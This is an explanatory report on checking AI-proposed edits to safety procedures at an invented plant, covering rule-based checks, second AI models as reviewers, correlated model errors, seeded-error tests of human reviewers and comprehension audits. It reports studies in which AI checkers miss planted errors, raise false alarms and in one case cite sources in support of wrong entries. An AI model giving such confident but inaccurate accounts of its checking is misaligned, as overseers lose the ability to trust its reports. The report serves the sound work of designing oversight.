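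In legal review, senior staff commonly reread between 5% and 15% of each reviewer's documents, according to Ahmadia and colleagues. At that rate, the invented site would reread 23 to 68 of the 450 edits that people there read each month. That is enough to identify a reviewer who misses a great deal, but not to show that errors are rare. If the second reader reread 30 of the 60 safety-relevant edits and found nothing wrong, up to four of the 60 could still be wrong at 95% confidence. At an hour per edit, that rereading would take 30 hours.

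The two uses of sampling call for different responses to an error. When a sample replaces close reading, an error means the unread edits can't be trusted, so the batch goes back. If the edits were sampled after approval, a qualified person has already read the faulty edit and missed the problem. The site then has to find out whether that reviewer had enough time, the right documents and the right knowledge, and which other edits they approved under the same conditions.

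The site also has to correct the approved document and find out whether anyone has acted on it. It can avoid most of that work by rereading the sample before the edits take effect, for example during the time Paducah leaves between approval and implementation.

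## Checking edits by program and by a second AI model

Software can check the 750 editorial edits that nobody reads at the invented site before they take effect. A program can compare all 900 edits with the approved text in seconds, and a second AI model can look for errors that fixed rules don't cover. Reviewers then spend time only on the edits that these checks flag, although there may be many.

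### Checks that need no judgement

A program that checks edits against fixed rules gives the same edit the same result every time, and a reviewer can see exactly why an edit failed. The table shows six such checks applied to the valve edit.

| Check | What the program does | Result for the valve edit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the declared passages changed | Compares the whole file with the approved master | Pass |
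| Numbers, units and limits are the same unless the submitter listed a change | Extracts them from both versions | Fail: "2.0" became "20" |
| Warnings and words of obligation are the same unless listed | Looks for warnings, "shall", "should", "must" and "not" | Fail: "should" disappeared |
| References resolve | Looks up every document, section and equipment number | Pass: V-12 exists |
| Terms agree across documents | Compares names with an approved list | Pass, if the program ignores the hyphen in "receiving-tank" |
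| Each new value matches its source | Looks for the value in the document the submitter cited | Fail: the tank's data sheet has no 20 bar |

The number check alone is enough to stop this edit. The missing "should" is also worth reviewing, because removing it turned a recommendation into an order. The site may well want that change, but it goes beyond improving the wording. Any failed check can automatically move an edit to a higher review level.

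These checks miss errors that don't change the numbers or key words. An edit that changes "Close valve V-12 at 2.0 bar" to "Open valve V-12 at 2.0 bar" passes all six checks. They also miss a gas test that is absent from both versions. If the data sheet itself is wrong, the program will accept a wrong value that matches it.

Simple comparisons can also raise false alarms. A program that compares only characters will flag a change from 2.0 bar to 200 kPa, even though the pressure is the same. DELEGATE-52's scoring programs avoid this by turning documents into structured data before comparing them. A site could do the same by splitting each step into an action, a piece of equipment, a value, a unit and a condition. Its program would then detect "Close" becoming "Open", as well as two valves exchanging their pressures, which a comparison of plain lists of numbers would miss. This approach takes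 a lot of programming and works best when the procedures follow a consistent format.

Even the simple checks could help the invented site considerably. In the earlier example, nine of the 900 edits classed as editorial were actually technical, and seven or eight of those nine took effect unread. If six of the nine change a number, a unit or a word of obligation, the program catches those six, and only two or three technical edits take effect unread.

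### Four ways to use an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can write a critique for the human reviewer, listing anything in the edit that looks wrong. This is the most open-ended use, so it can find problems that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but the model can also report problems that don't exist.

A second AI model can compare the old and new text and report whether an operator would do anything differently. For an edit that changes "Close" to "Open", it should report that the operator would. It can also check whether a cited page supports a claim, which is useful when the page words the point differently and a program can't match the text.

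The narrowest use of a second model is to ask it fixed questions, such as "At what pressure does the operator close V-12?" The model answers once from the old text and once from the new, and a program compares the answers. The model doesn't have to decide whether the edit is acceptable, and a person can check each answer against one sentence. But a fixed list of questions covers only the errors its author anticipated.

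### From CriticGPT to automatic code review

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs and describe them, then trained the model on people's ratings of its critiques.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program without help. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often kept or deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its output.

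By December 2025, OpenAI was automatically reviewing every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer reviewer that can read the whole code repository and run the code. In tests with GPT-5, the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it saw only the changed lines. An AI reviewer of procedures would probably also do better with the data sheet and related documents than with the redline alone.

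OpenAI's developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That suggests many comments were useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer bug fixes after release but give no figures, and OpenAI sells the tool. They warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

The team chose a reviewer that finds somewhat fewer bugs but raises fewer false alarms. In their formula, a comment is worth making if the expected saving from a correct finding exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. A wrong pressure limit can do far more harm than most software bugs, so by the same formula a plant should accept more false alarms than a software team would. A site that buys a code-review tool for its procedures may have to adjust the tool accordingly.

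### How many errors AI reviewers find

In more recent tests, ordinary AI models missed many planted errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The table gives the results when each reviewer received only the finished text.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
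|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

When GPT-5.4 also received the original request, it found 58% of factual errors and 53% of contradictions within a text, but only 21% of missing functions. A missing gas test would count as a missing function. On the tutorials, every reviewer from another developer scored higher than Claude did in any review of its own work. That is a reason to have a different model check written procedures, but Song did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

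Asking the same model to look again in the same session didn't help. On average, Claude's second pass found 22.7% of the errors, compared with 28.3% on its first, and a smaller share of its findings were correct.

These rates may be too pessimistic for controlled documents. Song's reviewers, like the doctors who checked AI-drafted messages, had no approved version to compare with the text. When a reviewer found a real defect that nobody had planted, the study counted it as a false alarm. The study has one author and has not been peer reviewed, and Song could not verify the records of Claude's reviews against the raw output. Song tested models from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

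An AI model can miss errors even when it has the source to check against. For *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data from published studies and asked an AI model to check the table against those studies. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and called the other nine correct. It also missed swapped rows and swapped columns, and cited page numbers in support of the wrong entries. Ordinary software that searched each study for its listed date would probably have done better on the dates.

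### False alarms

Most of an AI checker's flags can be false even when the checker is quite accurate, because most edits are correct. Suppose that 2% of the site's 900 editorial edits are wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It will flag about 14 wrong edits and 88 correct ones, so about one flag in seven will be correct. Reading all the flagged edits at four minutes each takes almost seven hours.

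False alarm rates differ greatly between models. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports a test in which several models checked 15 correct database queries for faults. One model wrongly flagged 47% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 33%, and two others flagged none. The differences were not statistically significant with so few queries, but at a 47% false alarm rate the site would have about 29 hours of reading, almost three times what it now spends on its editorial sample.

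Reviewers can't reliably save time by reading only the flags that the AI model labels serious. In Song's test, models from other developers gave their two highest severity labels to 70.0% of their correct findings, but also to 54.7% of their false alarms. Some false alarms came from gaps in the models' knowledge, such as claims that real software features didn't exist. A model could make the same mistake about a valve type newer than its training data.

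Flags can still work better than random selection for choosing what people should read. In *ACT as Human* (2025), people rechecked some of about 50,000 image labels. When GPT-4o chose the labels to recheck, 2,805 were already correct, compared with 4,866 when researchers chose the same number at random.

An AI model can also sort the alarms that ordinary programs raise. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industry study, found that the best method judged software warnings with 93–94% accuracy. The model's explanations cut the time a person needed to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. If a program flagged a change from 2.0 bar to 200 kPa, a model could explain that the two pressures are the same. It wouldn't find an error that the program missed, because it only sorts the alarms it receives.

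### What happens to the person's own detection rate

An AI critique helps only if the person keeps looking for other errors. Suppose a reviewer alone catches 60% of errors and an AI reviewer catches 40%. Together they catch 76% if their misses are independent. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only 45%, the pair catches 67%. If the reviewer catches only a third, the pair catches 60%, no better than the careful reviewer alone.

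Experiments on whether AI reviews help human reviewers have had mixed results. McAleese and colleagues found that people with CriticGPT's help wrote more complete critiques than people without it. But in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who received an automated review found no more planted problems than those who worked without one. Those automated reviews came from ChatGPT, which missed more than half of the problems on average. CriticGPT was trained specifically to write critiques, which may explain the difference.

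Both experiments used models from 2024, and newer field studies often measure time or preference instead of error detection. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared an AI review that developers saw at the start with one they could request. Developers generally preferred to start with the AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show that they found more errors. People may like an early AI review because it gives them less to do, which could also lead to automation bias.

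For safety-relevant edits, a reviewer can record their own findings before opening the AI critique. This takes a little longer, but it keeps the critique from influencing their first reading and lets the site see what the critique adds. Rule-based checks are less likely to bias the reviewer, since a list of every changed number directs attention to the new numbers without suggesting that they are right.

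### Why a similarity score is a poor test of meaning

A site might want software that rates how close an edited document is to the original and passes anything above, say, 95%. Laban and colleagues tested this idea on 9,851 pairs of original and reconstructed documents from DELEGATE-52. They rated each pair with several general methods and compared the ratings with those of their domain-specific programs. In one method, GPT 5.4 rated from 0 to 100 how similar the two documents were in meaning.

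Laban and colleagues concluded that general measures, including the AI judge, captured at most 25% of the variance in the domain-specific scores. This limit applies to the harder pairs, in which the two documents differed in length by no more than 20%. On these pairs, GPT 5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.474 with the domain-specific scores, or about 22% of the variance. On the full set, the correlation was 0.634, or about 40% of the variance, partly because any method can tell that a document has lost half its text.

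The harder pairs are more like edits to controlled documents, which usually leave the length almost unchanged. On those pairs, the AI judge did only slightly better than methods that count matching text, whose correlations were about 0.40. It also tended to overrate documents that looked similar but contained serious errors. A sixty-page procedure with one lost decimal point is almost identical to the original, so a high similarity score is accurate but doesn't reveal the error.

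This is a good reason not to approve edits based on a similarity score, but it doesn't rule out every AI comparison of meaning. The judge gave a single score for two whole documents. Comparing two sentences, or answering a question about one pressure, is much easier. The domain-specific programs were also the standard of correctness, so any flaws in them would lower the judge's apparent accuracy.

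### Errors that both checkers miss

A second checker can catch errors that the first one misses. If each checker misses 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of errors (20% × 20%). At the invented site, where 24 of the 1,200 monthly edits are wrong, about one error a month would get past both.

Now suppose that 15% of all errors are invisible to both checkers, perhaps because neither knows about the gas test. Each checker still misses 20% in total, so it must also miss another 5% of all errors, from among the 85% that are visible. That is a miss rate of 5 ÷ 85, or about 5.9%, on visible errors. If these remaining misses are independent:

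missed by both = 15% + 85% × 5.9% × 5.9% ≈ 15.3%

About 3.7 of the 24 errors now get past both checkers. One checker alone would miss 4.8, so the second catches only about one more error a month. Even a checker that caught every visible error couldn't bring the joint miss rate below 15%.

In one pair of runs in Song's study, Claude missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have escaped both models, but 65 did. Together the models found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by Claude. Much of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer, since the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song's headline pair was also among the best of the available combinations, and other mixed pairs found as little as 44.7%.

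Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how closely the errors of nine models from seven families correlate. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to comparing the meaning of an old and a new instruction. The average correlation was 0.39, where 0 means that one model's errors don't help predict another's and 1 means that both err on exactly the same items. This made the nine models worth about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual accuracy would almost always have been right. The study counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences.

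Better models can have more errors in common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. An AI judge also tended to overrate less accurate models, especially those from its own provider, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

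If both checkers miss a share m of errors and their misses have correlation r, then:

missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The table applies this formula to two checkers that each miss 20%.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Missed by both | Escapes from 24 wrong edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent checkers | 4.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.21 | Smaller open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 7.4% | 1.8 |
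| 0.31 | Claude and GPT-5.4, calculated from Song's counts | 9.0% | 2.2 |
| 0.39 | Nine models (Kohli) | 10.2% | 2.5 |
| 0.56 | Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 13.0% | 3.1 |
| 0.71 | The example with 15% invisible to both | 15.3% | 3.7 |
| 1 | Checkers with identical misses | 20.0% | 4.8 |

Only Song's models were looking for planted errors, so the other rows show plausible results but don't predict what a site will see. The 15% example is somewhat more pessimistic than any of these measurements, but the 4% figure is clearly too optimistic.

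Choosing a model from another company may not be enough. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges for online product data, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same provider and those from different ones. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. The smaller model also makes more mistakes, so a site would still have to check whether the pair catches more errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), agreement on wrong answers ranged from 0.465 to 0.021 across four pairs of models, so a site has to measure the pair it plans to use.

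The site also has to decide what to do when checkers disagree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but on some of those questions the others outvoted it. For controlled documents, having a person read any edit that either checker flags is safer. An error that only one checker catches then still reaches the reviewer, although the reviewer also has to read the false alarms from both.

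### Can an AI check replace human reading?

Supporters of AI checking can point out that human reviewers often miss errors. Doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors planted in AI drafts, and on the assumed detection curve a four-minute review catches only one error in eight. An AI checker checks the nine-hundredth edit as thoroughly as the first. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* concludes that AI could replace at least one round of manual review in processes that have several. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), AI checked about 7,000 entries in 200 applications, and the researchers judged that 76% of the checks needed no human validation.

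That 76% includes some checks with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit, because an evaluator would recognise the mistake immediately. At a plant, a misplaced digit can turn 2.0 bar into 20, and the mistake will go unnoticed if nobody looks at the edit. Opponents can also point out that an AI checker is most likely to miss the kinds of errors that the drafting model tends to make, and that people's misses may overlap less with those of AI models. In Kohli's comparison, the human annotators' votes carried more independent information than the nine models' votes.

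The law requires the quality unit to review every change to drug production procedures, so a check by a program or a second AI model cannot replace that review. Under FDA's terms for Purolea, a human would also have to clear an AI's verdict of "no errors found."

Where the rules allow a choice between AI and human review, supporters and opponents of the AI check need evidence from the same edits. A site could take a random set of AI-proposed edits and have them checked separately by an AI, by a human reviewer taking the usual time, and by an expert reading slowly. Supporters would need to show that the AI missed no more of the expert's findings than the ordinary reviewer did, both overall and among errors that could hurt someone. Opponents would need to show that the ordinary reviewer, in the few minutes available, caught errors that the AI passed.

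In such a test, a checker must catch all of about 60 wrongly changed limits to show, by the rule of three, that it misses fewer than 5% of them. At the site's 2% error rate, people would have to review about 3,000 edits to find 60 errors of any kind. Planting errors is quicker, but invented errors may not include the ones that the drafting and checking models both overlook. The site should therefore add real errors that people have found in its AI drafts, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

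Until a site has such results, AI checks are easiest to justify where they don't replace human review. At the invented site, that means using them on the 750 editorial edits that nobody reads. The 60 safety-relevant edits still need their full hour of human review, with the AI critique added to it. People should also keep reading the random sample of 150, even if the AI checker passes every edit in it, because the site can use that sample to learn what both the program and the AI model miss.

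## Testing the reviewers and deciding when to stop accepting edits

However much the software checks, the invented site still depends on three people to notice any wrong limit among 60 safety-relevant edits a month. Their signatures are evidence that they opened the edits, but the site has to test them to learn whether they would have noticed an error. It should decide before the test how it will respond if they do badly.

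### Placing known errors among the edits

The most direct test is to seed errors and count how many the reviewers find. This puts wrong text into the system that releases procedures, so most of the method is about making sure that the text can't be released.

1. A coordinator, who is not one of the reviewers, copies a waiting edit, sets the original aside and puts an error into the copy, for example by swapping two steps.
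2. A second person confirms that the altered text really is wrong.
3. The coordinator logs the edit's number, the original text, the altered text and the kind of error in a file that reviewers can't open.
4. The document system blocks the altered copy from release, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. The reviewer records a decision, learns straight away that it was a test, and then reviews the original edit from the beginning.
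6. Before each release, a program compares the outgoing files with the log. If it can't account for every seeded error, nothing goes out.

The block in step 4 is the main protection, because the comparison in step 6 works only if the log is complete. At a drug maker, a reviewer who signs a seeded edit also leaves a signed approval of a false limit in the firm's records. The test should therefore end after the reviewer decides but before they sign, and the quality unit should approve the method in writing.

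The coordinator should also include some edits that an expert has confirmed are correct. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar test for people who review AI decisions about individuals. One option in its *Human review* is "mystery shopping", where an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful.

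### What airports have learned from projected threats

Airports have the most experience with this kind of test, although the idea is older. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In threat image projection, software adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1% to 4% of the real bags a security officer screens. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reports whether it had projected an image. If it had, the officer must examine the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

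Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real items.

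But officers passed only 79% of the covert tests, lower than their hit rate for projected threats. Similarly, a site should treat its reviewers' score on seeded errors as probably too high.

It is less clear whether the tests make people more attentive. Airports hope they do, because projected threats give officers more threats to find and regular feedback. The hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had improved or had come to recognise the images. They also had no comparison group of officers working without projected threats.

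Some projected threats look artificial, so an officer may notice the artificial look rather than the threat itself. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 officers examine 600 images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without such images, officers at that airport would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%, a small effect.

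A seeded edit can look artificial too, for example if the coordinator types a clumsy sentence into fluent AI text. Real errors that people have found in AI drafts make more convincing seeds. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. A document site would have to replace its seeds much faster, because a reviewer who has missed a seeded error in a pressure limit will probably remember it.

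Buser and colleagues also warn that officers who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected nothing. A reviewer who questions a pressure limit and learns that it wasn't a test could make the same mistake. The limit then needs more attention, because the error may be real.

### How many seeded errors a site needs

Suppose the invented site seeds 20 errors and its reviewers find 12. Their detection rate is 60%, but with so few seeded errors the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The reviewers read 450 edits a month, of which nine would be wrong at the earlier 2% error rate, so they could be missing between two and five or six wrong edits a month. If they found 60 of 100 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 69%.

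Twenty seeded errors a month would make up about 4% of the edits that people read. If four were in safety-relevant edits, eight in other technical edits and eight in editorial ones, reviewers would spend about five and a half hours a month reading them. The site would then need five months to collect 20 results for safety-relevant edits. Seeding ten safety-relevant edits a month would shorten this to two months, but reading those ten would take ten hours a month.

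The site can measure its team this way, but it can hardly measure individual reviewers. At the airport, about 100 projected threats per officer were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker performers, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. Buser and colleagues recommend a more reliable score before an employer attaches consequences to it, such as compulsory training, and that took between 159 and 324 threats per officer. The officers saw 345 each in an average half-year, while three document reviewers sharing 20 seeded errors a month would see 40 each in the same time.

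If a test contains only ten seeded errors, a reviewer who normally finds 60% of errors has about a one in six chance of finding four or fewer, and about the same chance of finding eight or more. A manager comparing two reviewers based on these scores could easily send the better one for retraining.

### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

To estimate how many real errors remain in a set of edits, which seeding does not measure, a site can have two people read the same edits without seeing each other's comments. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Together they have found 16 different errors.

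The first reviewer found six of the second reviewer's ten errors, or 60%. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, then those 12 errors are 60% of the total, which must be 20:

total = first count × second count ÷ shared = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Four errors therefore remain unfound. Biologists use the same formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* applies the estimator to software defects.

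The estimate is sensitive to small differences in how many errors both reviewers find. If both had found five of the same errors instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, with seven still to be found. If both had found seven of the same errors, the estimated total would be about 17, with two still to be found.

The estimate is also usually too low, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If neither reviewer knows that a tank needs a gas test, the missing test won't be on either list, and the formula can't count it. Suppose there are six errors of this kind besides the 20. The reviewers' lists wouldn't change and the formula would still give 20, but ten errors would remain instead of four.

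Errors that are merely hard to find can also cause this problem. Suppose a set of edits contains 10 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 80%, and 20 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. On average, each reviewer finds 10 errors, and both find the same six or seven, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 15, half the true number.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found this tendency in real software inspections, where the estimates were usually too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends a method that allows for some errors being harder to find than others. The simplest form of that method gives 21 for the example above, so it makes little difference with only two reviewers. A site should read "four remain" as "at least four probably remain".

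The method also needs more errors than the site's reviewers would normally see in a month. It is more useful after an instruction turns out to be faulty, when two people reread all its output and want to know whether they can stop.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

A third approach is to ask people about edits they have already approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the paper by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield that also contains the GitHub data on falling comment rates, proposes this for companies that develop advanced AI. The people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research would explain it to an independent auditor without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depended on the work.

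| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Onboarding | Auditors with expert knowledge learn the company's systems and methods |
| Monitoring | They follow experiments, code changes and upcoming releases, and watch for signs that people have stopped inspecting AI output |
| Selection | They choose work to audit within a fixed budget, some of it at random |
| Audit | They study the work, call a meeting at short notice, question the people responsible and grade their understanding |
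| Response | The company can appeal, and must deal with any gaps in understanding |
| Strategic updates | A review board looks at trends across audits and checks the auditors' own standards |

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Participants explain how the work is designed, how it can fail and why they made the main decisions. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. At least one participant must be able to answer questions on each important aspect, but no one has to know everything. The auditors grade what participants understood when they approved the work, not what they learned later to prepare for the meeting.

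The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for filling a smaller gap. One critical gap causes a failure, which pauses dependent releases, including internal ones, until the auditors confirm the fix. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

Nobody has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a first pilot of at least 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of including at least one failure if a tenth of all work would fail. The pilot would take two auditors about three months of full-time work. The estimated total is 1,000 auditor hours and 150 hours of company staff time, or roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, excluding onboarding and setting up access. The company wouldn't have to stop anything, whatever the results.

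Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors asked poor questions. It could still show what an audit costs and how often two auditors agree on a grade.

### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues say people need to explain only what they designed, built and decided, not why a trained model behaves as it does. This is their reply to the objection that everybody would fail the test because nobody fully understands modern AI systems. The reply seems sufficient, since engineers could explain their own designs and decisions before AI wrote any of their work.

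People might also cram for the meeting, so the auditors prepare in secret, give little notice and ask follow-up questions that a rehearsed answer won't cover. This should catch someone who knows nothing about the work, though a quick learner with two days' notice might still pass.

A harder problem is that auditors may not want to fail anyone. An internal auditor may be pressured to let a release go ahead, and an external one may depend on the company for income or access. The proposed remedy is to use independent auditors whom the company doesn't choose, preferably under a legal mandate, though no such mandate exists. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

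Critics might also say the audits would make scapegoats of engineers who can't keep up with their AI tools. Bodkin and colleagues would hold teams responsible instead of individuals, and forbid the audits from affecting performance reviews. But if a release stops because one engineer couldn't answer a question, coworkers will know who it was.

A company could have a second AI system review the work, which would be much cheaper, but Bodkin and colleagues say nobody has shown that AI review is adequate without human understanding. They also expect competition to tempt companies to weaken the audits, and they think the best protection is rules that apply to every company.

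### What would carry over to controlled documents

The basic question used for research projects also works well for edits to procedures. An auditor, such as an engineer from another department, could pick an approved edit at random and ask the approver what an operator will now do differently, where each new value came from, and what would happen if it were wrong. These questions take minutes because a changed step is far smaller than a research project.

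The approver of the valve edit might say that the operator now closes V-12 at 20 bar. If asked for the tank's rating, they would either discover the 6 bar limit or admit that they never looked it up. But an approver who understood the system perfectly could have misread the pressure in the edit and still give the right answer, 2.0 bar, from memory, so the auditor has to compare each answer with the approved text. Seeded errors are a better test for such misreadings.

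An approver may also have forgotten an edit they understood well at the time. Reviewers at the invented site read 450 edits a month between them, whereas a research team may work on one contribution for weeks. It would be fairer to let approvers reread the edit and its sources for a few minutes, without the AI system's explanation, before answering.

When one instruction produced edits across the whole library, the person who ran it should be in the meeting, because they may be the only one who knows why the edits were made. If they can't explain the edits either, that is important evidence about whether the site should keep accepting edits from that source.

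A full audit would take 45 auditor hours, which is more time than one of the site's reviewers has for reviewing in a month. The site would have time for a half-hour version, but at two a month it would need 11 months to complete 22 audits, so it would be slow to notice a decline in understanding. The response to a failed audit would also need to change. Stopping a product release makes sense for an AI model, but a site can put one revision on hold and send the rest of that approver's recent edits to someone else.

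### Warning signs in ordinary records

Tests take time, so a site also needs signs that it can read from its existing records. Each of these can mislead.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve a larger share of edits | They are accepting edits without much thought | The drafts may have improved |
| They spend fewer minutes on each approval | They are reading too fast | The edits may be simpler, and a document left open counts as reading time |
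| They write fewer comments | Their attention is declining | Software may have removed the obvious errors first |
| The oldest waiting edits get older | Work exceeds capacity | Reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less carefully |
| People find more errors after release | More errors are getting past review | Staff may have become better at reporting them |

The last sign is the closest to what the site's staff want to know, but it can come years late. The site should therefore count these errors by the month reviewers approved the edit, not the month someone noticed the error.

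*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) gives an example of the first sign. People who tested generative AI systems could have an AI tool draft their reports, and they submitted 150 of 160 such reports without changing a word. One participant admitted not spending much time thinking about the content. That comment is more worrying than the 94% acceptance rate, which doesn't show carelessness on its own because the drafts may have been good enough to leave alone.

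The ICO's *meaningful human involvement* describes a similar pattern in recruitment. Employers said that hiring managers reviewed AI-generated scores for applicants, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring ones. The employers could not consistently show what they had done to prevent this.

The ICO tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision and to record the reason. A site could add those reasons to its record of proposed and final review levels.

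Good figures are also weak evidence, since stable measures don't prove that people understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues make this point and suggest using such figures only to decide what to examine more closely. A sudden change should lead to more seeded errors or a second reading of some approved edits, not directly to a shutdown.

### How curl dealt with too many reports

The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had to restrict submissions when their reviewers couldn't keep up. The project had paid people for reporting genuine security flaws since 2019. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), project lead Daniel Stenberg wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI output and about 5% described genuine flaws. The project was getting about two reports a week, so in half a year the team had read around 50 reports to find two or three genuine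 flaws.

Even at two reports a week, somebody had to investigate the security flaw claimed in each one. Stenberg complained in 2024 that well-written false reports take longer to reject, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Well-written but faulty document edits could also take longer to reject, since fluent wording gives a reviewer fewer reasons to stop reading early.

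The curl project stopped paying for reports of flaws at the end of January 2026. From February, people could report flaws through GitHub without a reward, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Ending the payments removed a reason to send bad reports, but the project didn't ban AI or limit the number of reports.

The invented reports had almost stopped by that spring, but the end of payments may not have been the cause, because AI tools had also improved. The workload remained, since better submissions also need review. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities that year and warned that the volume of findings would overload maintainers even more. A document site that stops bad edits could still receive more good ones than its reviewers can read, so it needs a limit on the number of edits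 as well as a standard for their quality.

### Limiting intake to measured capacity

Reviewing the invented site's 1,200 sorted edits takes 100 hours a month, screening takes 20, and the seeded errors add 5.5. The total is 125.5 hours, but the reviewers have only 120.

Suppose the site aims for 85% utilisation, or 102 hours, to keep waiting times reasonable. The seeded errors take up 5.5 of those hours, leaving 96.5. Review and screening take an average of six minutes per edit, so the site can accept about 960 edits a month. If other qualified people did the screening, it could accept about 1,160. A drug maker that had to read all 900 editorial edits, at two minutes each, could accept only about 830 and would have to do its own screening within that.

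A limit on review hours works better than a limit on the number of edits, because a submitter could stay within 960 edits while sending 20 more safety-relevant ones than usual, which would take 20 extra hours. When the month's hours run out, the site should return further edits unread, because queuing them only postpones the problem. Submitters who know the limit also have to choose which edits they want most.

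The site should adjust the limit in response to test results. If reviewers missed too many seeded errors in one-hour reviews of safety-relevant edits, the site might allow two hours for each review. The 60 safety-relevant edits would then take all 120 hours, so the site would have to accept fewer of them or refuse nearly all other edits.

### Returning batches and suspending a source

A site that returns whole batches after a serious error also needs a rule for submitters whose batches keep coming back.

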